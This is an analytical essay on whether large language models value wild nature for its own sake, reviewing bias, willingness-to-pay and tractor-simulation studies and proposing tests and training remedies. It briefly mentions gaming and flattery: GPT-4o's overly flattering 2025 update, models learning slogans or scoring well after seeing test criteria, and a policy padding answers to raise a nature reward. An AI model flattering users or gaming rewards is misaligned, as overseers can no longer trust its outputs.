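*Towards Addressing Anthropocentric Bias in Large Language Models* (Grasso, Locci and Di Caro, 2025) examines how GPT-4o writes about nature when it isn't asked to judge nature's value. The study used requests such as "What are animals for?" and "Provide a description of wolves", each in a neutral version, a version that called for a human-centred view, and a version that called for a nature-centred view. GPT-4o answered each of the 48 resulting prompts ten times.

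The researchers then picked out 424 terms from the answers that present nature as useful to people, such as "meat", "fur" and "skiing". Excluding common words such as "the", these terms made up 37 per cent of the words in the neutral answers, 45 per cent in the human-centred ones and 30 per cent in the nature-centred ones. Grasso and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a strong human-centred bias.

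The model may still value wild nature for its own sake despite these figures. A question about what mountains are for invites a list of uses, and several of the other prompts concerned farm animals or pets. Even a devoted conservationist would probably mention milk when describing cows. Judging whether 37 per cent is high would require human answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o also began with human uses when it described rivers, but with ecology when it described trees and mountains.

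The same test in other languages gave lower figures. Grasso and Locci's *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o* found that such terms made up 21 per cent of the words in neutral German answers and 25 per cent in Italian ones. Grasso and Locci suggest that the training text or the structure of the languages may explain the difference. A 256-token limit on the German and Italian answers may also have contributed, because it could have cut off uses mentioned late in an answer.

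Their Italian results also appear to contain a mistake. They report that the terms made up 13 per cent of the words in the nature-centred answers, but their counts (3,282 out of 12,319) give 27 per cent, which also fits their significance test. Asking for a nature-centred view therefore didn't reduce the share of these terms in Italian, although it did in English and German.

A model can describe nature's uses and still agree that nature matters apart from them. Hupont and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 27 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some were nature-centred, such as that nature deserves protection "for its own sake". Others were human-centred, such as that protecting nature guarantees people a comfortable life. The model's average rating was about 5.2 for both kinds. The two views are compatible, since many people value a forest both for its timber and for its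 existence. The model gave statements hostile to environmental protection an average of only 2.2, so it wasn't simply agreeing with everything.

Grasso and colleagues' measurements still matter for the official who asks only for the cheapest reservoir site. If a model's answers include nature's value apart from use only when someone asks about it, the answer she gets may leave it out.

### Cautious advice, and actions that nobody has tested

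Models have also drawn criticism for their advice on environmental problems. Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues asked two chatbots from OpenAI and two from Anthropic 14 questions about each of nine problems, including deforestation and biodiversity loss. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), three researchers each asked every question, which produced 1,512 answers.

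The chatbots favoured modest remedies such as public education and new technology. They rarely mentioned investors' responsibility, and the newer models were no better than the older ones. Van der Ven adds in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?* that the chatbots blamed governments far more often than businesses and avoided suggestions such as rethinking endless economic growth.

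This is weak evidence about how much the chatbots value nature. Someone who cares deeply about a forest might still propose an awareness campaign to save it, because they think campaigns work or want to avoid a political argument. Van der Ven and his colleagues judged the answers by what they believe the problems require, so a model could share the public's preferences exactly and still seem too timid to them. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also long out of date.

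More recent tests still mostly ask models for opinions. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to vote in a hypothetical referendum on water quality. None of these studies gave a model a task in which sparing a wild place made the work slower or more expensive.

Such a test would be easy to set up. The tester could give a model mapping software and a budget, and ask it to plan the route of a power line. The shortest route crosses a bog that appears on one of the maps but not in the instructions. In different versions, going round the bog adds 1, 5 or 20 per cent to the cost. The tester counts how often the model chooses the detour and how often it tells the user about the bog, then repeats the task with a disused car park in the bog's place.

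### How the findings fit together

The findings come from different tests with different standards of comparison.

| Study | What the models did | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaung | Chose between options with a cost | People in 21 countries | Higher willingness to pay |
| Kunkel and colleagues | Rated statements | The German public | Mostly greener, but usually within the normal range |
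| Grasso and colleagues | Described animals and landscapes | The same model with other instructions | Many terms about human use |
| Van der Ven's study | Explained problems and suggested remedies | The researchers' list of biases | Cautious advice |
| Christian and colleagues | Scored 7,530 things as the "greatest ever" | Users of a ranking website | Low ranks for some natural things |

A single model could produce most of these results, depending on the question. It could list drinking water, farming and transport when asked what a river is for, keep a river wild when the alternative is a small saving, and recommend public education when asked how to protect rivers in general. People's answers vary with the question in the same way.

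The last result comes from reward models trained by other developers, not from finished language models. Some were built on Gemma 2, one of the models Jaung tested, but Google trained its own version separately. The low ranks therefore don't contradict the high willingness to pay.

Models also differ from one another. *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (2025) gave five models questionnaires about sustainability 100 times each and found significant differences. Jaung's three models differed as well. GPT-4o's choice of words may therefore be weak evidence of how Llama or Claude would treat the valley.

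The choice experiments deserve the most weight as evidence of existence value because only they require a model to give something up, even if hypothetically. The studies of language are more useful for predicting what a model will mention without a reminder. The questionnaires are the least informative of the three because a model can agree with a pro-environmental statement for many reasons and without giving anything up.

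### Why none of this shows what RLHF did

All these studies tested models after training had finished, so a high value for wild places could come from the text the model first learned from, the example conversations, the developer's written rules or the preference data. Jaung's explanation points to the text. Kunkel and colleagues think the later training stages probably play a central part, especially in the largest commercial models.

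Several of the tested models, from a German series called Sauerkraut, share a base built on Llama but gave noticeably different answers, so later training can change a model's attitudes. The differences need not come from RLHF, however, because fine-tuning can also consist of training on example conversations alone.

A high value on nature in the finished model does not show what effect RLHF had. The raters may have rewarded concern for wild places. The reward model may have neither rewarded nor penalized it, leaving the starting model's concern intact. RLHF may even have weakened a concern that was originally stronger. Only a comparison of the same model before and after RLHF can distinguish these cases.

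Developers keep copies of a model from each stage, and some publish them. A tester could give every copy the choice between flooding the remote valley and flooding the quarry. The base model may not answer a direct question, so all the copies should complete the same unfinished sentence, such as "After comparing the two sites, the panel recommended the". The tester then compares the probabilities of "northern" and "southern", exchanging the sites as before. A car park in place of the valley again serves as a control. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

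| Stage | Chance of sparing the valley | Chance of sparing the car park |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 50% |
| After example conversations | 60% | 50% |
| After RLHF | 75% | 60% |

The model already leaned towards sparing the valley before RLHF, so RLHF does not account for all of the final 75 per cent. A test of only the finished model would not reveal this. RLHF doubled the odds of sparing the valley, from 1.5 to 3, but it also multiplied the odds of sparing the car park by 1.5, so only a factor of about 1.3 is specific to the valley.

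Even that change may not come from the raters' views on nature, because reward models inherit some leanings from the base model. To test this, the developer could train two reward models from the same base, one on all the preference data and one without the comparisons about wild nature, and then run RLHF several times with each, because results vary between runs. If the two sets of finished models spare the valley equally often, the raters' choices about nature made no detectable difference.

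If a dataset contains perhaps a hundred relevant comparisons, removing them could have an effect too small to detect. Reversing the raters' choices in those comparisons would be a stronger test, because it roughly doubles the contrast. If the finished model still treats the valley the same way, its tendency to value wild places almost certainly came from a source other than these comparisons.

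## Testing whether a model's valuations are coherent

A model's choices can imply a high willingness to pay for nature even if they don't reflect a trade-off between nature and money. The model may have learned to give high scores to anything that sounds like conservation, and an analyst who fits a formula to its choices could still get a dollar figure. Economists have the same problem with people, so they check whether survey answers respond sensibly to cost, scope and other details. These checks are easier to run on a model because a tester can repeat the same question hundreds of times without earlier answers affecting later ones.

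### Six models vote on cleaner water

In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (September 2026), Alexander and Kling applied the economists' checks to six language models, using a published survey that the economist Catherine Kling had worked on. In the original survey, researchers asked 2,000 households around the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers whether they would pay between $20 and $750 a year in tax for cleaner water (Barncard, 2023, *Clearer picture of watershed quality helps people put dollar values on improvements*). A six-level scale ran from a natural state to extreme degradation, with icons showing where people could swim, wade, fish or boat.

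The models received the survey's wording but not the scale's published name, which might have helped them recall the study. Each model advised a household of four and could reason freely before voting yes or no. The adviser's role makes inconsistency easier to judge, because an adviser who recommends paying less for more clean water has made a mistake, while a person who offers less may be tired or confused.

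The survey had nine scenarios, which combined three improvements in water quality with three places. One improvement raised all the water by one level. "Minimum Level 3" raised any worse water to Level 3. "Minimum Level 2" raised any worse water to Level 2, the next level up, so it included everything in Minimum Level 3 and more. The places were the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, and the whole region, which included the home watershed and was about 25 times larger.

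Alexander and Kling tested ten annual taxes, from $20 to $3,000 for five years, and three household incomes ($35,000, $75,000 and $200,000). They collected ten votes on every combination, which gave 9 × 10 × 3 × 10 = 2,700 votes per model, or 16,200 in all. They defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes. The first round was exploratory, but before the second round they recorded their predictions about income and the larger region.

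### How the votes responded

Two models hardly reacted to cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when a household earning $75,000 would have paid $15,000 over five years. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o reacted to the price of cleaning up a distant watershed but approved almost any tax to clean up the household's own watershed. Only the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, clearly voted yes less often in both places as the tax rose, with support falling to 0 and 8 per cent at $3,000 a year.

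The scope test compared the two minimum standards. A model valued Level 2 below Level 3 in only one case, Haiku at the lowest income, and the difference was small enough to be chance. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems, because a model that approves every tax has no measurable limit for either programme. Alexander and Kling left such ties unscored, and they note that many other comparisons passed by default because the taxes stopped at $3,000.

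The models' valuations were also consistent with expectations for distance and income. The models valued a distant watershed less than the household's own in all 33 scored comparisons, and their values did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons. They were less consistent when the area was enlarged. The whole region contains the local watershed, so it should be worth at least as much. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the local watershed in five of eight.

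The final check was whether different questions led to the same answer. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, depending on the scenario. Yet Haiku voted yes at a cost of $3,000 for a household with less money. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

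Haiku's votes therefore look more like general approval of clean water than a judgement that it is worth $3,000 a year. The order of the options could also explain the votes, since the prompt always listed "No" first and Alexander and Kling had not yet tried the reverse.

### Coherent answers can still differ from people's

Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test of economic theory that Alexander and Kling could score, but their valuations were far higher than people's. At an income of $75,000, a curve fitted to the votes gave valuations averaging about four times the human means for Sonnet 5 and six times for Terra. The table shows the two minimum standards, in dollars a year.

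| Programme | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed, Level 3 | 217 | 1,220 | 1,184 |
| Own watershed, Level 2 | 492 | 1,808 | over 3,000 |
| Distant watershed, Level 3 | 95 | 485 | 541 |
| Distant watershed, Level 2 | 225 | 651 | 801 |
| Whole region, Level 3 | 207 | 1,058 | 1,747 |
| Whole region, Level 2 | 463 | 1,753 | over 3,000 |

Some of the gap may come from the range of taxes, which stopped at $750 for people. But the models' relative values also differ from people's. In their own watershed, people would pay 2.3 times as much for Level 2 as for Level 3, while Sonnet 5 values Level 2 only 1.5 times as much. Sonnet 5 therefore passes the scope test, but its values change less with scope than people's do. Its discount for distance is closer to people's, as it values the distant watershed at 36 to 40 per cent of the local one, compared with 44 to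 52 per cent for people.

In the human column, people valued the whole region slightly less than their own watershed, although the differences are small enough to be chance. A model that matched these averages exactly would fail the test that Sonnet 5 and Terra passed. A tester therefore has to report a model's coherence separately from its resemblance to people.

A 10 per cent rise in income, between $35,000 and $75,000, raised the two newest models' values by roughly 10 to 22 per cent, whereas surveys of people usually find a rise of well under 10 per cent. Such a model would exaggerate how much more rich people would pay than poor people to protect a place.

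Even perfectly coherent answers could come from a rule of thumb. Suppose a model always recommends paying up to 1.5 per cent of income for the local watershed, half as much for a distant one, and a fifth more for the stricter standard. For a household earning $75,000, it would recommend at most $1,125, $562.50 and $1,350. A model following this rule would pass the tests of cost, nested scope, distance and income without weighing what happens to the river. Alexander and Kling acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out such a rule, and that the models may have learned from economists' papers which answers pass the tests.

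These votes also don't isolate existence value, because an adviser could recommend Level 2 so that the family can swim. Payments for distant water are closer to non-use value, but people may visit it or have relatives there. Lupi, Herriges and colleagues (2023) found in *Getting off the ladder* that combining several services into one water-quality index can hide trade-offs between them and, in some scenarios, lower the estimated benefits. We can't tell from a single scale like this how much of a model's vote is for swimming and how much is for the river's existence.

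### The same problems with hotel rooms

Models can also value things other than nature incoherently. Reusens and colleagues gave models 240 choices between hotel rooms in Hong Kong. Several small models tended to pick the first room regardless of what it offered, or made choices that implied they preferred higher prices. The three larger models' choices made more sense, but scaling their values by a single factor would not match them to people's. They valued access to the hotel's club at two to four times the human figure of HK$437, but a harbour view at only HK$116 to HK$511, compared with HK$771 for people.

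When the researchers removed breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, the value of access fell by almost half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value roughly doubled for one model and more than quadrupled for the other two. A loving description of a valley might raise its value in the same way, so the description of the alternative should be equally long and warm.

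Facts about the user had even larger effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheapest room for a student on a tight budget. When the user was a business traveller whose company was paying, the model's valuation of club access rose from HK$849 to about HK$92,600. Every version of a test should therefore describe the household identically.

### A scope test for a species nobody will see

A study of people in Ontario provides a template for testing existence value. Rudd, Andres and Kilfoil (2016), in *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk*, asked about two small fish that few would have heard of. One was the pugnose shiner, a minnow that would vanish from Canada without help. One programme would keep it there as an endangered species, and a larger one would improve its status to "threatened". The costs ranged from $5 to $100 per household a year for twenty years.

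Households would pay an average of $12.16 (Canadian) a year for the smaller programme and $25.11 for the larger. They would pay $64.83 for the fastest recovery of the lake sturgeon, a better-known fish that also has use value. These amounts rise, as they should, with scope and use value. But a second sample would pay $79.98 to improve the prospects of five little-known wetland fish, while a third would pay only $58.49 for a large increase in wetlands that would help the same fish and provide many other benefits. Rudd and colleagues call this implausible.

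A moss is a better subject than a fish for testing the model because it cannot suffer. Suppose the moss grows only on one cliff in the remote valley, where nobody will ever see or use it, and will certainly die out if the government does nothing. Three alternative programmes would give it a 30, 60 or 90 per cent chance of surviving. If its survival is what matters, the last programme should be worth about three times as much as the first, since it gives the moss three times the chance. This test is stricter than the water test, which required only that the better programme be worth at least as much as the other.

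Another version keeps the 90 per cent chance but produces ten times as many plants. This should add little existence value, which depends mainly on whether the species survives. A further version adds that the same moss is safe in another country. The existence value should fall sharply, because the species is no longer at stake. To add use value, the prompt can mention that chemists expect to make a medicine from the moss.

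The tester should name the moss in every version or in none, because naming a species may change how much people value it. Rudd and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay as much for one named moth as for 25 unnamed species.

The tester then presents each programme at a range of taxes, from $1 to a sum that the model nearly always rejects. The tester also swaps the order of "Yes" and "No", and asks the same questions about a disused car park. The model has no information about whether the household it is advising cares about moss, so its votes partly reflect its assumptions about people. To test those assumptions, people should vote on the same versions at the same taxes, and the tester should compare their votes with the model's.

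The model should vote on programmes instead of rating how good they are, because its ratings may barely change with the amount at stake. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how gains and losses of different sizes would feel, one at a time. Under the fitted curves, doubling an amount changed the rating by only about 1 per cent in the least sensitive case and 29 per cent in the most sensitive. Even with votes, the tester should show the three survival chances separately to some copies of the model and side by side to others. If the values rise with the chance of survival only when all three are shown together, the model may just be putting the numbers in order.

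### Making the model act

A model gives up nothing when it votes, so a tester also needs to see what it does when protecting something makes its own task harder. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive simulated tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took two units of fuel. Four of these models had also voted on water quality.

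| Model | Voted yes to the $3,000 tax | Drove over animals, told to act morally | Drove over animals, not told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 17.8% | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 0.4% | 100% |

GPT-4o mini would let a household pay almost any amount for clean water, but would not use a little fuel to spare a pig. This shows that generous votes are a poor guide to action, though it doesn't prove inconsistency, because water and pigs are different goods. Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. Adding four lines about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's rate from about 3 to 18 per cent.

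The experiment concerns harm to animals, but several of its controls would work for the moss. Hitting a rock used up ten units of fuel, and every model avoided rocks, which shows that they took fuel losses into account. When told to act morally, most models spared animals far more often than hay bales, so they were not just avoiding every obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, avoided nearly everything, including the bales. About a fifth of the detours required no extra fuel, and increasing the fuel required showed how much each model would use to spare an animal. Sonnet 5 hit 17 per cent of animals when the detour required one unit of fuel and 39 per cent when it required eight.

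All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, although some of the wild animals could also count as pests. If they are right, a wild species with no owner or use may do worse when a model acts than the model's votes suggest.

Other experiments have found similar gaps between models' choices and their behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested gave high weight to the environment in one-off decisions, but that their moves in strategic games implied substantially lower weights. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The rankings derived from these choices predicted about 94 per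 cent of further choices. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to try harder, judges preferred the resulting work 77 per cent of the time.

The evidence is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how persistently models worked at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the donation. But a model can protect the moss by choosing a different route, without trying harder.

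The penalty for taking that route has to matter to the model. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), two Claude models kept choosing a favoured theme about a quarter of the time even when it cost them many coins, but it was unclear what the coins meant to them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and found that the models avoided tedious ones. If protecting the moss took more steps, a model might refuse to do it because of the extra work.

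The power-line test suggested in the previous section needs only small changes for the moss. The model plans a road through the valley on a public budget, and a note on the map says that the shortest route would destroy the only cliff where the moss grows. The detour takes the same number of planning steps and costs the equivalent of $0, $1, $10, $25 or $50 per household. In addition to the usual car park version, the tester includes one that replaces the cliff with unstable ground that would cost the project money, to check that the model reads the map. The tester runs every version with and without an instruction to act morally.

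### Existence value, a slogan or indifference

The invented figures below show how three models might answer. Every row except the last gives the highest tax per household that each model would approve.

| Version | Existence value | Learned slogan | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of survival | $10 | $60 | $0 |
| 60% chance | $19 | $60 | $0 |
| 90% chance | $28 | $65 | $0 |
| 90% chance, ten times as many plants | $30 | $65 | $0 |
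| 90% chance, moss also safe elsewhere | $3 | $60 | $0 |
| 90% chance, likely medicine | $75 | $70 | $45 |
| Disused car park | $0 | $15 | $0 |
| Highest cost accepted for the road's detour | $25 | $0 | $0 |

The value the first model gives the moss rises almost in proportion to the chance of survival and nearly disappears when the moss is safe elsewhere. The medicine adds to that value, but the model still gives the moss some value without it. The second model gives the moss the highest figure in the first five rows, but almost nothing in the description changes that figure, and the model then chooses to build the road over the cliff. Haiku's votes on water are a more extreme case, with no limit. The third model values the moss only for the medicine.

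Real models will probably give mixed results. One might vote like the first model but plan the road like the third, which would mean that it can predict what people value but doesn't use this when it acts. Another might route the road around the moss however much the detour costs, because the map marks the moss as rare. The cost ladder would reveal this, since people who value the moss would stop paying at some point. A rule of thumb about income and survival chances could produce the first three rows of the first column, but not the drop when the moss is safe elsewhere, unless someone had built that in.

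## Ways to put existence value into training

If a model ignores the moss, or praises it and then recommends building the road over it, the developer can change the training in several ways. Which one will help depends on what went wrong. A written principle may be enough if the model has learned what people value but doesn't apply it. If raters never had a chance to choose between answers that differ on this value, the developer needs to collect new comparisons. If raters did choose but the fitting lost what a minority cared about, the developer has to combine their judgements differently. The same methods can also correct a model that overvalues nature.

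### Written principles

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are published documents that describe how each company's models should behave. To cover existence value, such a document needs wording that still applies to the remote valley when no visitors, animals, climate damage or heirs are involved. A rule against cruelty to animals wouldn't apply in that case. A general instruction to avoid harm would apply only if the model counts the loss of a place as a harm to the people who wanted it to exist.

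OpenAI's most basic commitments contain no such wording. The red-line principles in the 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) start from human safety and human rights. They cover matters such as mass violence, weapons, child abuse, surveillance and privacy, but do not mention species or wild places. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

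OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, which would include most decisions about unvisited valleys. The revised Spec therefore rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected by the model's work. A model could count as affected everyone who would regret losing the valley, or only the people who would use the electricity.

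The Spec's guidance on side effects is more relevant. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that under this guidance the model should minimise irreversible actions and favour reversible approaches, while balancing this against finishing the task quickly and well. Krutilla's case against damming canyons also rested partly on irreversibility. But the 2025 Spec's examples of irreversible side effects, sending an email and deleting a file, are actions the model takes itself. When an official floods a valley on a model's advice, the official takes the irreversible action. Mowshowitz also notes that the revision moved the guidance from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override.

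Anthropic's constitution relies less on rules. Anthropic says it replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations, hoping Claude would apply the reasoning to new situations. The constitution explicitly instructs Claude not to harm non-human animals, according to *CompassionBench*, a Faunalytics article about a test of how models reason about animal welfare. That instruction would cover the pigs in the tractor experiment but not a moss.

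A written principle affects a model only after the developer turns it into training examples. Anthropic has Claude use its constitution to write conversations where the constitution is relevant, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. To cover existence value, a developer could add a principle such as "If a plan would permanently destroy a wild place or species, count what people would give up to keep it, even if nobody will use it." A model could then write thousands of requests about reservoirs and power lines, produce two answers to each, and choose the one that fits the principle better. This could quickly produce 10,000 comparisons on conservation, far more than a general dataset is likely to contain.

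Animal welfare provides some evidence that the method works. CaML, the group behind the test, scores answers on 13 criteria, including whether the model considers the animals that a decision would affect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best after Opus 4.5 had scored worst, and CaML attributes the improvement to the constitution's instruction on animals. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. In a more direct experiment, CaML added 3,000 synthetic items to the training of a small Llama model, and the model's score rose from 0.555 to 0.723. However, CaML campaigns for such training, and its test measures what models write, not what they do. Models that saw the criteria in advance scored almost perfectly, so a model could do well by learning what to say.

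OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, so it might learn only a slogan about nature. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited.

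Another weakness of the example principle is that it instructs the model to count what people would give up but doesn't specify how much that is. The AI judge has to supply the amount, and if it overvalues nature, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the water study, the next model would learn the same exaggeration. A developer therefore needs figures from people even when an AI system does the ranking.

### Better questions for raters

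People can supply those figures if the developer writes comparisons designed to elicit them. Detecting a 55 to 45 preference reliably takes nearly 800 relevant pairs. A developer could write that many directly, while finding them among ordinary comparisons might require collecting about 800,000.

The pairs should vary the place and the cost. For example, a thousand people could each judge four pairs drawn from twenty combinations of four places and five household tax amounts. Each combination would get 200 judgements, enough to estimate the share choosing protection to within about 7 percentage points. Fitting a reward model to these choices would train it to reflect the fall in support as the tax rises, which ordinary preference data hardly show.

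Raters should answer as citizens. The instructions could ask which advice a government should follow if every household, including the rater's, had to pay the stated tax, rather than which reply is better written. The tax would still be hypothetical, but the developer could truthfully say that the choices will influence a model's advice to governments, so raters would have some reason to take them seriously.

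With this method, the reward model may learn to favour any mention of nature if the answer that defends nature wins in nearly every pair. The set should therefore include cases where the tax is so high that most people accept the dam, requests where nature is irrelevant, and the disused car park. Several people with different views should write the descriptions, because presentation can sway the answers, as it did in the Danish survey.

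### Public input and deliberation

Developers have also asked the public to help write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about a thousand Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a model on it. Roughly half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

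OpenAI has run a similar programme called collective alignment. In 2025 it asked about a thousand people in different countries to judge model answers, and compared their judgements with the Model Spec. OpenAI says various kinds of public feedback have led to many changes in the Spec since 2024.

Both exercises asked how a model should behave in general, so neither could show how much people would pay to preserve a valley. People asked for rules about chatbots are also unlikely to think of a bog. An organiser can add a statement about unused wild places to the ballot, but if supporting it costs voters nothing, the result still won't show how much they care. Preference data has the same problem. The statement should therefore come in several versions, each with a different household tax.

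A deliberative panel gives people more time. Organisers choose members at random from the population, and the panel spends several days hearing from ecologists, engineers and people who need the electricity before making recommendations. This addresses the complaint that survey respondents invent a value for a place they have just heard of. It also suits Sagoff's view that citizens should give reasons, because members have to defend their recommendations to one another.

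A panel is too small to provide precise figures. If 100 members split about evenly on a question, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points even if they voted independently, which they don't after days of discussion. The choice of speakers can also sway them. A panel is therefore better suited to writing the principle or deciding which losses deserve special protection, and a larger survey is better suited to estimating what people would pay.

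### Combining judgements differently

With good comparisons, a developer can still lose existence value by mixing them with hundreds of thousands of others. One remedy is to train a second reward model on the conservation comparisons alone and add its score to the general one:

total reward = general reward + w × nature reward.

Meta kept such scores apart when it developed Llama 2 in 2023, training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Suppose the general reward falls by 0.01 for each dollar of household tax, and the nature reward scores the answer that spares the valley 0.5 higher than the alternative. With the weight w at 1, sparing the valley earns the higher total reward up to a tax of $50. Raising w to 1.25 moves the limit to $62.50, the average in the invented survey. The developer can see this weight and correct it in either direction, which is hard to do when a single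 network learns both rewards.

But training will push the language model towards easy ways to raise the nature reward, and adding a sentence about biodiversity to every answer might be one. The developer can apply the nature reward only to prompts where a wild place is at stake, but then has to recognise those prompts, including the official's request for the cheapest site. The general reward may already favour nature, so the developer should compare the combined reward with human choices.

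Another remedy is to model the disagreement between raters instead of averaging their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed how ordinary fitting follows the majority, proposed giving each answer a range of possible scores. Suppose flooding the valley scores 1 for 80 per cent of people and −3 for the other 20 per cent, while sparing it scores 0 for everyone. Flooding has the higher average, 0.2, but is far worse for the people who mind most. A cautious developer could rank the answers by their scores among the least satisfied tenth of people, which would put sparing the valley first.

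That rule gives a great deal of power to any minority with strong feelings, including one that badly wants the dam. The developer would still need the questions about cost to learn how strongly the minority feels. It may be better to have the model describe the disagreement in its answer, saying that most people would accept the dam and that some would regard the loss as serious.

Adapting the reward to each user is less suitable. In tests by Ghate and colleagues, describing the user's values and style raised the best judge's accuracy from 42 to about 75 per cent. Such adaptation is useful for choosing a tone or a recipe, but the valley's existence value belongs to everyone who cares about it. A model that matched its advice to the official's values would ignore the other people who care about the valley.

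### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists use a rule called the safe minimum standard for losses that are hard to price. Under this rule, society keeps enough of a species or habitat for it to survive, unless the cost is unacceptably high. Ciriacy-Wantrup, who also first suggested contingent valuation, proposed the standard in 1952, and Richard Bishop gave it its usual form in 1978. Crowards recommends it as a way to add ethical concerns to a cost-benefit analysis, which is otherwise done as usual, but within limits set by broader social imperatives.

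To apply the standard in training, the developer would subtract a large penalty from the reward for any answer that recommends an irreversible loss, such as the extinction of the moss, if avoiding the loss would cost each household less than a fixed limit of, say, $200. Above that limit, the penalty would disappear and the model would weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way. The developer would need only a rough limit, not an exact price for each species. And if sparing the moss turned out to be a mistake, it could be corrected later.

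The difficulty is deciding what counts as unacceptably high. In the invented survey about the valley, only 15 per cent of households voted for protection at $200. A limit at that level would make most households pay more than they want to, so existence value alone can't justify it. Supporters of such a limit have to appeal to a duty towards other species or to the risk of an irreversible error. A developer who wants only to reflect public preferences should set the limit much lower.

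The standard also depends on what counts as the thing at risk. If the country has forty similar valleys, a rule that protects the habitat may let the ministry flood one after another until only a few remain, while a rule that treats every valley as unique would penalize almost any reservoir. The model can apply the rule only if it has the information that the moss grows nowhere else, which a planning brief may not mention.

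OpenAI uses rules that users can't override only where it thinks them necessary, and otherwise prefers defaults. The safe minimum standard could also be a default. The model would choose the plan that avoids the irreversible loss, give the extra cost, and switch to the cheaper plan if the user explicitly asked for it.

### The Tagus experiment

Changing what a model recommends may not change what people decide. Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026), in *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making*, trained a language model on ecological data about the Tagus estuary in Portugal so that it could represent the estuary's non-human life. They compared this assistant with a human-centred one in a task where participants chose a site for an imaginary university campus.

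The biocentric assistant led participants to reflect more on the environment when they justified their choices, but it did not significantly change their final decisions. They may have considered the estuary and still preferred the same site, or they may have repeated the assistant's arguments to support a choice they would have made anyway.

An adviser has not necessarily failed if decisions stay the same. An official who learns what the reservoir would destroy and builds it anyway has at least made an informed choice. But developers should not count on better advice to save many valleys. The experiment is also weak evidence about a model that plans a route itself, where the model's own weighting determines what happens to the bog. The assistant also represented non-human interests, so its advice could go well beyond the value that people place on the estuary's existence.

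### Objections

Some models may already value nature more highly than people do, as Jaung's results and the water study suggest. Giving nature more weight in such a model would make it a worse guide to what people want. Developers therefore have good reason to test a model before choosing a remedy, and to use comparisons that include costs, since these can lower its valuation as well as raise it. But a model that votes generously for nature can still neglect it in other tasks, as GPT-4o mini's driving showed. A developer may need to lower a model's estimate of what a household should pay while also increasing the attention it gives to a bog on a map.

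A more serious objection is that protecting wild places can deprive poor families nearby of grazing, firewood or fishing. The remote valley has no neighbours, but many real wild places do. Suppose that sparing a valley is worth $62.50 to each of a million households, or $62.5 million in all, and costs 2,000 poor families $5,000 each, or $10 million. The households that benefit could compensate the families in full and still be better off. In practice, governments often don't pay such compensation, so the families bear the loss for other people's benefit.

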